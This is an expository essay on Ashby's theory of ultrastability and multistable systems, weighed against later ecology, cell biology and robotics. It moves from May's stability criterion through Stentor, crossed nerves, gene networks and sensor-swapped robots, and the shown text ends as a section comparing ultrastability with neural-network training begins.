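For twenty variables this is about one in $10^{48}$, whereas $1/2^{20}$ is about one in a million. The square appears because the roots of a random matrix tend to keep apart, so putting them all on one side of zero means pushing every pair closer together. Ashby's matrices were not symmetric, but their roots also keep apart, so an estimate of one half per variable was probably too high.

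Ashby returned to the problem with Mark Gardner in 1970. They used a computer to test systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, each with negative self-feedback, and varied the connectance, the proportion of possible connections that were present. The systems tended to be stable up to a certain connectance, beyond which stability dropped abruptly.

Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out what happens when the number of variables is large. In his model each variable returns to rest at a rate of 1 when left alone. A proportion $C$ of the possible connections is present, and their strengths are random, with a mean of zero and a typical size of $s$ (their standard deviation). The system is almost certainly stable if

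$$s\sqrt{nC}<1$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. The random connections by themselves have roots that fill a disc centred on zero, with radius $s\sqrt{nC}$. The self-feedback moves the whole disc one unit to the left. If the radius is less than 1, every root then has a negative real part.

The quantity $nC$ is the average number of inputs to each variable, so a large system can be stable if each variable has few inputs or the connections are weak. If each variable has four inputs, $s$ must be below 0.5, whether there are a hundred thousand variables or a billion. If each has 10,000 inputs, $s$ must be below 0.01.

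In 1985 Joel Cohen and Charles Newman published counterexamples showing that the condition can fail without further restrictions on how the strengths are drawn. It works when the strengths are independent and come from one well-behaved distribution, which is unlikely to be true of a brain. The condition also covers only small disturbances around a resting state, whereas Ashby also counted a system that cycled endlessly within limits as stable. Valves can deliver only limited current, so a growing swing may level off before it reaches a critical state.

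With those reservations, May's result counts against random search in a large, evenly connected system. Well below the threshold, the first draw is nearly always stable, so no search is needed. Well above it, a stable draw is so unlikely that searching is hopeless. Repeated draws help only in a band around the threshold, and this band narrows as the system grows.

### Variables that are inactive much of the time

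Ashby's remedy was to let many of the main variables stay constant for much of the time. He called a variable a part-function if it stays constant during some periods and changes during others. Examples are the pressure on a brake pedal during a journey and the pressure on the sole of a foot during a walk. Anything that responds only above a threshold, such as a nerve cell, tends to produce part-functions.

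A variable that is not changing cannot pass a change on. If two parts affect each other only through a third, they are independent while everything in the third stays constant. Ashby described the two parts as separated by "a wall of constancies". The wall can be temporary, as in a telephone exchange, where the same equipment connects different callers at different times. When a learner-driver changes gear, the car may veer towards the pavement. An experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering, yet still coordinates hands and feet in an emergency stop. Adaptation therefore requires some activities to be independent and others to be coordinated.

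Ashby measured the difficulty of stabilising a system by the proportion of parameter values that fail to stabilise it. He proved that a system of $N$ part-functions, of which $k$ are active on average, is as difficult to stabilise as one of $k$ variables that are always active, other things being equal. If each active variable halved the chance of success, a system of a thousand variables with ten active would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of stabilising on each trial. With a trial every two seconds, the search would take about 34 minutes on average.

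However, this applies only while the same ten variables are active. When the animal does something else, another ten become active and need a stable arrangement of their own. If the two sets overlap, the second search may undo the first arrangement. Ashby said the total time would "very roughly" resemble the time taken when variables settle one after another, but this assumes most earlier arrangements survive.

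### Many small ultrastable systems

They certainly survive if the parts are completely separate. Ashby cited an experiment by the zoologist George Parker, who fed a sea-anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials the tentacles on that side accepted only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side, the animal took both again, and that side had to learn separately.

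An animal made of many separate ultrastable systems would avoid two failings of the homeostat. It would improve gradually, as one part after another found a stable field, and it would keep what it had already learned. But its parts could not coordinate with each other. If one tentacle learned to reject paper, its neighbour would not benefit, and separate learning by the teeth and tongue would not stop the teeth from biting the tongue.

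So Ashby wanted something in between. His multistable system consists of many ultrastable systems whose main variables are part-functions and affect one another. Each subsystem has its own step-functions, which jump only when its main variables reach a critical state, and each jump directly alters only that subsystem. Different situations also activate different sets of variables, which Ashby called dispersion. This begins in the sense organs, since light with a wavelength of half a micrometre excites the eye but not the skin, while radiation beyond about 0.8 micrometres warms the skin without affecting the eye. If learning about fires and learning about birds use largely different step-functions, learning about birds need not erase what was learned about fires.

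Subsystems have to develop coordination by interacting with each other. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes a passage from the 1960 edition in which a subsystem B interacts first with A and later with C. Once B and C have settled, B may no longer suit A. If so, the next interaction with A changes B again. B stops changing only when its settings are stable with both A and C.

This is the problem of the twenty environments on a smaller scale. If one in ten of B's settings suits A and one in ten suits C, about one in a hundred suits both. With ten partners, about one in ten billion suits them all. Multistability therefore makes the search time depend much more on how many partners each subsystem has than on how many subsystems there are. It works well if each subsystem has few partners.

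Whether it is small depends on the surroundings as well as on the brain. Ashby (2008), in *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter reissued from the 1960 edition, distinguishes environments whose parts communicate richly from those whose parts communicate little. On an index card about the *multistable system*, he also noted that one part can communicate with another through the environment. If one group of neurons works the hands and another works the feet while flying a helicopter, the two groups are connected even with no nerve fibres between them. Changing one of a helicopter's controls usually means adjusting the others. Many everyday tasks, such as opening a tin and tying a shoelace, don't affect each other in this way.

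In an example from May, twelve species that interact at random with a connectance of 15 per cent have essentially no chance of being stable. If the same number of interactions falls within three separate groups of four, each group has a connectance of 45 per cent and the chance that all three are stable is 35 per cent. Yet $nC$ is 1.8 in both cases, so May's formula for large systems does not distinguish them. The improvement arises because the groups are so small that the threshold is gradual and a group can be stable by chance. In 2016, Jacopo Grilli, Tim Rogers and Stefano Allesina studied larger ecological networks and found that dividing a network into groups had at most a moderate stabilising effect. The greater benefit for Ashby is that each group can find its own stable field and keep it.

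They can do this only if the right subsystem changes when something goes wrong. In the ring of three homeostat units, the uniselector made up for Ashby's reversed connection by altering a different one. That was harmless because the machine had nothing else to preserve. In a large system, such a repair could ruin a part that was working well. Ashby gave a chapter of the 1960 edition to "ancillary regulations", the extra arrangements that a large system needs to adapt in a reasonable time. He attributed these arrangements to natural selection, and Malapi-Nelson quotes him as saying, "There is no other source."

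This gives the genes a larger role than they had in the original theory. It need not conflict with Ashby's argument that there are too few genes to specify every connection, because a rule such as "change the part that was active when the trouble began" could cover millions of connections. But blind trial and error is then only part of the explanation, and evolution has already made the trials more likely to succeed.

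### DAMS, the machine after the homeostat

Ashby tried to build a multistable system as his next machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System (DAMS). *Other Index 4*, his card index to the journal entries about it, describes it as 100 valves connected at random. Neon tubes were to supply the part-functions, since they conduct only when the voltage across them is high enough, whereas the homeostat's wires conducted all the time. Ashby hoped that one region of the machine could settle and become isolated while the rest went on searching, so that the machine could take on a new task without losing its adaptation to the last one.

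Ashby found DAMS very hard to design because he could not trace how the wiring would affect the performance. He then reasoned that, by his own theory, he should not have to, and decided to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". By the time DAMS had ten valves, he found it "exceedingly difficult to understand".

According to Malapi-Nelson, Ashby watched the machine for two years and it never achieved any stability by itself. The index suggests a more mixed record, with entries for the number of resting states in DAMS, habituation (a weakening response to a repeated stimulus), and a "higher order stability" in the number of neons lit. This last entry presumably means that individual tubes went on and off while the total stayed fairly steady. But no entry describes a machine that learned one task and kept it while learning another.

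Ashby also recorded his own diagnoses on the cards. He thought DAMS was too small to show multistability. He also thought it needed much more internal independence to have many resting states, and that joining its parts at random gave no particular reason to expect such independence. His third diagnosis was that the neons did not do the job of the homeostat's relays. A relay closed only after a failure, but a neon could light when nothing had gone wrong.

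Ashby neglected DAMS from March 1953 to August 1956, and a later card reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". Malapi-Nelson concludes from this that models based on behaviour alone break down beyond a certain complexity, and that structure matters after all. The point about structure seems right. But the failure of DAMS does not refute the theory of multistable systems, because by Ashby's own account DAMS never became one. It did leave the theory without a demonstration like the one the homeostat had given for ultrastability.

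### Simon's watchmakers

Cosma Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists both May and the American social scientist Herbert Simon among the people Ashby influenced. In 1962 Simon published a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 small assemblies.

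Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a piece. The average number of additions needed to complete an assembly of $m$ pieces is

$$\frac{0.99^{-m}-1}{0.01}.$$

For Tempus, $m$ is 1,000, and a watch takes about 2.3 million additions. For Hora, $m$ is 10, each assembly takes about 10.6 additions, and a whole watch takes about 1,170. Tempus therefore needs roughly 2,000 times as long, though Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000. Simon argued that complex organisms could evolve in the time available only if there were stable intermediate forms.

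Hora's method depends on each unit staying intact when she puts it down, and on the finished units working when she joins them. Nothing guarantees the second. Ashby gave this example of a three-variable system:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-3&-2&2\\-6&-5&6\\-5&2&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each variable is stable alone, and each pair is stable if the third variable is held fixed, but all three together are unstable. A small disturbance to the full system eventually doubles about every 2.5 units of time. A builder who tested every variable and every pair would not detect this instability.

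Simon's answer assumes that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems. In a building with thick walls, for instance, the air within each room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms take far longer to disappear. In such a system, a unit that works alone will usually go on working when weakly connected to others. Hora also had a plan of the watch. A blind search would have to discover which parts belong together as well as how to connect them, a problem the parable leaves out.

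### Powers's search with a direction

William Powers, an American control theorist, kept the random changes but made better use of each one. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, he proposed that persistent error in certain vital quantities makes a nervous system reorganise itself at random. He later modelled the process on the random turns of swimming bacteria. In this model, a set of parameters drifts in a random direction for as long as the error falls. When the error rises, the system picks another direction at random.

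The saving can be enormous. Suppose the error is simply the distance $r$ between the current values of $n$ parameters and the one best set of values. About half of all random directions bring the parameters closer at first. If a direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the direct route, following it until it stops helping leaves a distance of

$$r\sin\theta .$$

With many parameters, most directions are nearly at right angles to the direct route, and the average of $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/n$. Each successful direction therefore removes about $1/n$ of the squared distance. Since only half succeed, reducing the distance to a tenth takes about

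$$2n\ln 100\approx 9.2\,n$$

directions, or 9,200 for a thousand parameters. A homeostat-style search that drew fresh values from anywhere within the original distance would have one chance in $10^{1000}$ of landing that close.

For this to work, the system needs a graded measure of error, whereas the homeostat's relay registered only whether a magnet was past its limit. A small change in the parameters must also produce a small change in the error, and reducing the error step by step must lead towards a good setting, not to a poor one that no small change can improve. If two connections both need reversing, and reversing either one alone makes the error worse, the method will keep turning back before it has reversed both. Timing is again a problem, because a magnet that is already swinging outward may keep moving that way for a moment after its connections have improved, and a system that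 judged too soon would abandon a good direction.

Simon used a safe to show how much depends on the problem. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred positions each, so a burglar who tries the combinations in turn needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct position, he needs only about 500. A sound lock gives no more feedback for nine correct dials than for none, so the burglar has neither the partial successes that Ashby and Simon require him to keep nor the falling error that Powers's method follows.

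## Do living things and later machines adapt in this way?

Besides machines, Ashby used examples from animals to support his case for ultrastability, ranging from a single-celled pond creature to monkeys with surgically crossed muscles. In each example, an animal in difficulty tries one action after another and stops when the difficulty ends. An ultrastable system behaves this way, but so would an animal that goes through a stock of inherited responses, or one that corrects itself by a rule that already points roughly the right way. All three can succeed, so the failed trials are the place to look for a difference.

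### A single cell in a stream of particles

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors its narrow end to pond debris and lives in a tube of mucus. Hair-like cilia around its wide end draw water and food towards its mouth. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how the cell responded when he let grains of carmine, a red dye, drift into this current. At first it went on feeding, then it bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia and threw the water away from its mouth. If that failed too, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it skipped the earlier responses and contracted at once, repeating this for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it contracted so violently inside the tube that its narrow end came loose, and it swam off to settle elsewhere.

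Ashby saw a close resemblance between *Stentor*'s behaviour and an ultrastable system, provided that *Stentor* contains step-functions. But his definition of trial and error requires that a new trial have no special relation to the last one, and the sequence Jennings described runs from mild responses to drastic ones. Bending disrupts the cell very little, contracting stops it feeding, and leaving means abandoning its home. A blind search would be no more likely to produce this order than any of the other 23 possible orders of the four responses.

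For decades biologists doubted that the sequence existed. Two psychologists, James Reynierse and Gary Walsh, tried and failed to reproduce it in the 1960s, but they had used *Stentor coeruleus*, a related species that prefers to swim and left when the carmine arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the original species. Carmine rarely affected their cells, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in water that contained a little sodium azide, a poison, and made 57 video recordings.

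Very few of the cells went through the whole series, and individuals varied a great deal, but the order was far from random. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. In a separate count, 44 cells contracted and also showed a milder response, either bending or altering the beat of their cilia. The milder response came first in 40 of them, where an even split would have been 22. The first result may be partly mechanical, since Jennings had seen contractions tear the foot loose. The second is better evidence of an inherited order, because a cell can contract without having bent.

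Dexter and colleagues did find something that looks like chance, in the timing of the cell's departure. Among the 44 cells that detached, the proportion still in place after $k$ contractions fell roughly as

$$e^{-0.689\,k},$$

so about half of those remaining let go after each contraction, however many had gone before. They compared this to tossing a fair coin. However, their table of results also lists 26 cells that never detached while the camera was running, including one that contracted twenty times. Counting those as well gives 44 detachments in 174 contractions, or about one in four. The choice may be random, but the apparent fairness of the coin comes partly from leaving out the cells that stayed.

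Jennings's claim that the cell later goes straight to contraction matters most for Ashby, because it implies a lasting change inside the cell. In *Cellular Cognition*, a commentary on the new experiments, Marshall (2019) points out that they did not test this claim directly. He found six relevant cases with two rounds of stimulation in the published sequences. In five of them, the first response began with a reversal of the cilia and the second with a contraction. If each case had an even chance of showing this pattern, at least five of the six would show it about one time in nine, so this is only a hint. Marshall compares the cell to a digital circuit that moves through a series of states and holds each one until something resets it.

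Such a circuit would contain step-functions, so Ashby may have been right about that part of the mechanism. But the cell uses a few ready-made responses in a preferred order, and chance seems to affect mainly when it leaves. The evidence supports an evolved repertoire much more than a blind search.

Ashby's next example, a rat on an electrified grid, has the same weakness. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks, and after about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Rats jump and bite when something attacks them, so these movements were hardly chosen at random from all possible ones. The improvement over ten trials also looks more like the gradual learning of Thorndike's cats than the behaviour of a machine that stops changing at its first success.

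### Crossed nerves and muscles

Ashby's most striking evidence came from surgeons who had done to living animals what he did to the homeostat when he reversed a connection. In 1915 Marina reported that he had detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached each in the other's place, so that a contraction that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. Yet once the wound had healed, the two eyes still moved together. Later the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a monkey's arm. In Ashby's account, the arm's movements were badly uncoordinated at first, then improved until the monkey moved about more or less normally.

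Ashby explained both results by arguing that the spinal cord, nerves and muscles are part of the cerebral cortex's environment, just like a lever on a food box. Crossing the muscles is then like rebuilding the box so that the monkey has to push the lever instead of pulling it. An ultrastable cortex would compensate for either change in the same way.

Sperry drew nearly the opposite lesson from his work as a whole. When he crossed nerves to opposing muscles in the hind legs of rats, the foot moved down when it should have moved up, however long the rats had to relearn. He also crossed the sensory nerves of the two hind feet, so that a shock to the right foot made the rat lift the left. One rat with a sore on its right foot hopped about holding up the healthy left one. Its response stayed the same, although the injury persisted, the response made it worse and the rat had plenty of time to change.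 A homeostat in that position would have started searching at once.

Experiments on the eye gave similar results. Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs and newts by 180 degrees, and after their sight returned they struck downwards at prey above them and never corrected the mistake. In 1956 the psychologist Eckhard Hess reported on chicks wearing prism goggles that shifted their view about seven degrees to one side. The chicks pecked to one side of the grain, and after a few days their pecks fell closer together but were just as far off target.

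In 1945 Sperry reviewed decades of reports that animals readjust after this kind of surgery. He concluded that nervous systems reorganise much less than people had claimed, and that many of the experiments had not ruled out simpler explanations, such as cut nerves growing back to their original muscles. The monkeys in his 1947 paper did improve. He attributed this to learning in the higher parts of the brain, which could hold back or override the reversed movements without changing the older coordination. In 1983 Hans Forssberg and Gunnar Svartengren found a similar result in cats. They moved a muscle that extends the ankle so that it bent the ankle instead, and when the cats walked, the muscle kept contracting at its old point in the step.

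Ashby could explain these results by saying that a monkey's cortex contains step-functions that its errors can trigger, while a rat's leg circuits do not. This is reasonable and fits his claim that the cortex does the compensating, but it makes the theory much less informative about real animals. Saying that an organism must be ultrastable does not predict which reversals it will overcome, because that depends on which parts of its nervous system evolution has left open to change. The evidence is that rats, frogs and newts have inherited circuits that persist even when they do harm, while monkeys learn to correct their movements. These results do not show that the monkeys' learning is blind. To establish that, an experimenter would have to show that a monkey's later mistakes were no closer to the right movement than its earlier ones.

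### Bacteria that drift out of a bad state

Blind search makes most sense where an animal has no inherited response. Cells often lack one, because possible environments far outnumber the responses evolution could have prepared. Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes*, built an artificial case in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* by giving it two sets of genes that switch each other off. One set makes a green fluorescent protein and an enzyme that produces glutamine, a nutrient the bacterium needs. The other makes a red protein and an enzyme that overcomes the effects of the drug trimethoprim. They included no sensor that could link a glutamine shortage or the drug to the set of genes that deals with it.

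The cells nevertheless turned on the right genes. They turned green without glutamine and red with trimethoprim. When a different drug slowed their growth instead, they turned either green or red.

Most of the early shift in colour came from cells that changed their own state, rather than from the multiplication of cells that had arrived at the right colour by chance. Kashiwagi and colleagues tested this by counting cells soon after the change of medium. Between half an hour and two hours after the loss of glutamine, the greener part of the population gained about 15 million cells per litre, the rest lost about 12 million, and the total hardly grew. Growth of the fitter cells contributed later, but the researchers could not determine from this experiment how much each process mattered. In another test, they swapped the two enzyme genes and left the switches alone. Each medium then turned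 on the opposite switch, which is strong evidence against a hidden sensor attached to the original switches.

They explained the result by random fluctuations in gene activity. A starving cell makes and dilutes its proteins slowly, but the fluctuations stay about as strong as before. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the cell's deviation from a resting state and $A$ its general activity, so that

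$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-A\,x+\text{noise}.$$

If the noise has strength $\sigma$, the variance of $x$ settles at $\sigma^2/2A$. When the activity $A$ falls to a tenth of its value, the typical deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the cell is much more likely to switch to the other state. Once the cell makes the enzyme it needs, its activity recovers and the same noise can no longer push it out of its state.

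This resembles Ashby's principle that bad arrangements do not last, and it needs no relay or threshold. But the homeostat changed its wiring, whereas these bacteria keep the same genetic wiring and move between its two resting states. Engineers had also ensured that, for each problem, one of the two states would solve it. The experiment therefore supports adaptation by blind change, but only between two ready-made responses.

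*A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation* (Furusawa and Kaneko, 2008) argues from a mathematical model that noise should select the faster-growing state in any growing cell whose gene activity fluctuates. *Epigenetic Ratchet* (Himeoka and Kaneko, 2020) extends the idea with chemical changes that make many patterns of gene activity barely stable, so a cell would have far more than two states to drift between.

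### Yeast with rewired genes

Evidence from yeast is closer to natural conditions but harder to interpret. *Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations* (2011) describes yeast in which researchers had put a gene needed to make histidine, an essential nutrient, under the control of the system for digesting galactose. Glucose shuts that system down, so cells moved to glucose without histidine faced a serious threat that no yeast had met before. The population adapted within about ten generations and stayed adapted for hundreds. The paper cites earlier work by the same group as showing that the adaptation was not caused by selection of a few lucky cells.

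*Cellular Plasticity Enables Adaptation to Unforeseen Cell-Cycle Rewiring Challenges* (2012) reports a similar recovery after a different rewiring. Gene activity changed across the whole genome, and it changed differently when the experimenters repeated the test. This is what we would expect from a blind search, and the homeostat also ended up at different settings when given the same wiring twice. But stress might have disrupted many genes at random while a more specific mechanism restored growth. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would have to show that the irregular changes themselves restored growth.

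Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, propose that each gene conducts a search with a direction. If a gene's activity has just risen and the cell's health has improved, the activity rises further. If health has got worse, the activity falls. Writing $E$ for the activity of one gene and $F$ for the health of the cell, their rule is

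$$\Delta E_t=k\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\Delta F_t\,\Delta E_{t-1}\right)+\text{noise},$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is $+1$ for a positive number and $-1$ for a negative one. All the genes use the same signal about health, so each one gets credit and blame for what the others did. If a thousand genes matter equally and all change at random, the signal points a given gene in the right direction only about 51 per cent of the time. That small bias is enough. In a simulation of a thousand genes, the activities drifted close to their best values.

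To test the idea, Freddolino and colleagues put a gene that yeast needs to make uracil under an artificial switch with no recognisable connection to the cell's own controls. They then spread the cells on plates without uracil and added a drug that made the cells need more of the gene's product. Most cells did not grow for days. Then between one cell in ten and one in 100,000, depending on the switch, began to grow and founded colonies. When the researchers attached identical copies of the switch to the needed gene and to a useless one, the needed gene became more active than the useless one in the growing cells.

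That last result shows that the change happened at least partly at the gene itself, but a simpler process would also produce it. *Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population* (2011) describes genes that turn on and off at random, regardless of what the cell needs. If the gene a cell needs happens to turn on and stay on, the cell grows and its descendants all have that gene active. The low success rates fit this process at least as well as a rule that pushes every cell in the right direction. The colonies are good evidence for random change followed by retention, and weaker evidence for the directed rule.

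### Exploratory adaptation in large networks

None of these experiments shows whether a blind search could work through the enormous number of possible connections among a cell's genes. Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2017), in *Exploratory adaptation in large random networks*, simulated this, and their model is the closest modern relative of the homeostat in biology. Each gene's activity $x_i$ follows

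$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j W_{ij}\tanh(x_j)-x_i ,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$. The function $\tanh$ levels off at $\pm1$, so no gene can push another without limit. A weighted sum of all the activities,

$$y=\sum_i b_i x_i ,$$

stands for some property of the cell that has to stay within a certain range. While $y$ is outside the range, every connection strength wanders at random. Once $y$ is back inside, the wandering stops.

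The changes are as blind as Ashby's, since a connection is equally likely to get stronger or weaker whether or not that helps. But the connections in Schreier and colleagues' network drift by small steps from their present values, while a uniselector jumped to an unrelated value. Their network also has to keep only one overall quantity within limits, whereas each of the homeostat's magnets had its own limit.

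In networks of up to about 200 genes, the pattern of connections made little difference to success. With 1,500 genes it made nearly all the difference. The simulations turned on hubs, genes that act directly on a very large number of others:

| Network of 1,500 genes | Share that settled within the time allowed |
|---|---|
| Some genes are outgoing hubs | about 50 per cent |
| The same pattern with every arrow reversed | about 3 per cent |
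| No hubs | about 0 |
| No hubs at first, then eight outgoing hubs added | about 40 per cent |

The second row is the most informative. Reversing every arrow leaves the roots of a matrix unchanged, so a stability test like May's gives the same result for the first two rows, yet one kind of network succeeds about seventeen times as often as the other. Schreier and colleagues suggest that a hub can move many genes together, so that random changes add up to a consistent shift in $y$ instead of cancelling out. They also found that networks with outgoing hubs more often come to rest without any search, so much of the success that seems to come from the search may be due to the structure.

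The search itself had some effect. In one test, $y$ entered the required range only 2 per cent of the time when the connections stayed fixed, but with the search, about 20 per cent of the networks found that range and stayed there.

Real gene networks contain hubs of this kind, regulators that control hundreds of other genes. The simulation therefore supports the idea that blind random change can adapt a large system if the system already has a suitable structure, which evolution provides in a cell. But this is only a simulation, and even among the favourable networks, half failed to adapt in the time allowed.

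### Steadiness without a set point or a search

Recent work on growing cells separates two parts of Ashby's theory that the homeostat combined. Biswas, Salman and Brenner (2026), in *Emergent Homeostasis and Degeneracy From Multi‐Dimensional Attractors*, argue that a cell can keep many quantities in proportion without comparing any of them with a set point. Two substances that help to make each other are enough to show how:

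$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=4x_2,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=x_1 .$$

Both amounts grow for ever, but their ratio $r=x_1/x_2$ obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=4-r^2 .$$

The ratio settles at 2 whether it starts at 3 or at 1, though no part of the system stores the number 2. When the cell divides evenly, both amounts halve and the ratio stays the same. If the cell divides unevenly, the ratio changes, and growth then brings it back to 2.

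If that is how real cells work, their growth rates should vary most just after division and become more alike as the cycle goes on. Biswas and colleagues found this pattern in data from two kinds of bacteria and from mammalian cells. They also found that lines of *E. coli* in the same experiment could keep different average sizes for many generations while growing at the same rate. Size itself apparently has no single correct value. What has to hold, on average, is

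$$f\,e^{\alpha\tau}=1 ,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the cell that remains after division, $\alpha$ is the growth rate and $\tau$ is the time between divisions. A cell that splits in half needs $\alpha\tau\approx0.69$, and it can get there by growing fast and dividing often or by growing slowly and dividing rarely.

This supports Ashby's view that a system can be stable without a preferred value stored anywhere inside it, but it does not support ultrastability. The correction is built into the way the substances make each other, and the cell does not discard arrangements or try new ones. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop with a set point may be a simplified description of the same dynamics, so they do not reject control theory.

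### Robots with their sensors swapped

People who wear goggles that swap left and right move clumsily at first, but most of them learn to get around again. In 2000 Di Paolo asked whether Ashby's principle could let a simulated robot adapt in the same way. The robot had a round body, two wheels and two light sensors, and a small network of artificial neurons connected the sensors to the wheels. It had to approach lights that appeared one after another.

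Each neuron had upper and lower bounds on its activity. As long as the activity stayed within them, the connections into that neuron kept their strengths. Outside them, the strengths began to change. One of the rules, slightly simplified, was

$$\Delta w_{ij}=n_{ij}\,p_j\,z_i\,z_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activities. The factor $p_j$ is zero while neuron $j$ is within its bounds, and otherwise it is positive or negative depending on which bound the neuron has crossed. The number $n_{ij}$ sets the speed and direction of change for that one connection. Di Paolo thus kept Ashby's second feedback loop but changed what it did. The activity of neurons took the place of the magnets' deflections, and a definite rule took the place of the random table.

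Di Paolo used artificial evolution to choose the rules. This method scores many robots, copies the best with small random changes and repeats this over many generations. Robots scored higher for getting close to the lights and for keeping their neurons within bounds. Their sensors were connected normally throughout.

He then swapped the evolved robots' left and right sensors, which made them turn away from each light, much as an automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards makes every roll worse. Neurons went out of bounds and connections started to change. After passing many lights in the wrong direction, some robots began to approach them again, although none had met this problem during evolution. Others approached lights well with normal sensors but never recovered after the swap.

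The failures occur because the rule for changing connections does not directly involve light. A robot recovers only if losing the lights pushes its neurons out of bounds and finding them brings its neurons back. Rewarding robots both for finding lights and for keeping their neurons within bounds makes this link likely but does not guarantee it. If a robot's neurons stay within bounds in the dark, its connections do not change. In 2008 Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to strengthen the link, to make it harder for a robot to keep its neurons within bounds while failing at its task.

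The robot's connections change according to rules selected by artificial evolution, not at random. These rules can be well directed for the neurons themselves, but they use no information about whether the robot succeeds in reaching a light. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Ashby's two-loop arrangement can deal with a reversal nobody prepared it for, but not evidence for his blind search.

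Eduardo Izquierdo, Miguel Aguilera and Randall Beer analysed ultrastability in 2013 in very small networks of the same general type, where it is possible to work out how changing connections alter the behaviour. Even a single neuron that acts on itself shows why a directed rule can do without random trials. Let its internal state be $y$, its activity $z=1/(1+e^{-y})$, its connection to itself $w$ and its outside input 2:

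$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-y+w\,z+2 .$$

With $w=0$, the neuron settles at an activity of 0.88. Suppose its bounds are 0.25 and 0.75, and that $w$ falls slowly whenever the activity is too high. The activity then falls too, and $w$ stops changing at about −1.2, when the activity reaches 0.75. Because $z$ is never negative, lowering $w$ always reduces the neuron's input, so a designer knows in advance which direction to change $w$. If $w$ rose instead, the activity would climb towards 1 and never return within bounds.

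Nobody can give such a rule in advance for the robot as a whole. A stronger connection from the left sensor to the right wheel may steer the robot towards a light or away from it, depending on which side each sensor is on. Ashby wanted random trials for this kind of problem.

### Homeostats in software and on wheels

Franchi's 2013 simulations stayed closer to the original machine. He rebuilt the homeostat in software, including the uniselectors and their random settings, and used the simulated units to steer a simple vehicle that responds to light. He kept the blind search but changed the environment it had to deal with. A vehicle's movements alter what its sensors receive next, so a bad setting also changes the situation in which the next setting has to work.

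In 2015, Battle built a physical robot based on a machine Ashby had only imagined, a mobile homeostat that seeks bright places. It could move forwards, backwards and sideways, and turn. Part of a mobile homeostat's feedback loop runs through the floor, the motors and the light in the room, whereas every signal in the original machine passed through wires that Ashby had laid. The mobile version is therefore a better test of whether the method can handle surroundings that nobody has fully described.

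It also makes bad trials more harmful, because a robot that moves the wrong way may hit a wall, whereas the homeostat's magnets only swing on a bench. Suppose each of the three kinds of movement has its own sensor and needs only the right sign, with no interaction between them. One setting in eight is then correct, and a blind search takes eight trials on average. At the homeostat's pace of two or three seconds a trial, the robot would spend about 14 to 21 seconds on wrong settings before finding the correct one. These machines show that random reselection can control a simple body, but they are not evidence that animals use it, because their designers chose the search.

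Engineers who want a robot to recover quickly from damage generally no longer use blind search. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret demonstrated a six-legged robot that could find a new way of walking within about two minutes of losing the use of a leg. Before the damage, they had used artificial evolution in a simulator to collect thousands of different gaits, with a predicted speed for each. The damaged robot tried the most promising gait, measured its actual speed, and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits before choosing the next. It stopped once it had found a gait nearly as fast as the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

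This is trial and error with real failures, and like the homeostat, it stops when it finds something good enough. But the gaits came from evolution, a stored prediction determined which to try, and each failed trial lowered the ranking of all similar gaits.

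## How far does ultrastability resemble the training of a neural network?

Most current AI systems get their abilities from a search that ends before anyone uses them, as the six-legged robot did with its gaits. This search, called training, changes a network's internal settings until the network performs well, which sounds much like what the homeostat did.

In the preface to *Design for a Brain*, Ashby wrote that the book develops, in a sense, a theory of the "natural selection" of behaviour patterns. Unstable arrangements in a nervous system tend to destroy themselves, so stable ones tend to replace them, much as successful forms in a species tend to replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed.

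The comparison leaves out inheritance. A successful animal has offspring that resemble it with slight differences, so the next round of selection starts from variations on what succeeded. The homeostat kept a good setting but made no copies of it, and if it lost that setting, the next one it tried was not based on it. Ashby's summary in the 1960 edition, which *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* reprints, treats reproduction as a special case of the tendency of every system of the kind he studied to go towards states that resist change. It describes forms that lead to further copies of themselves as "specially resistant".

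### Can a machine outdo its designer?

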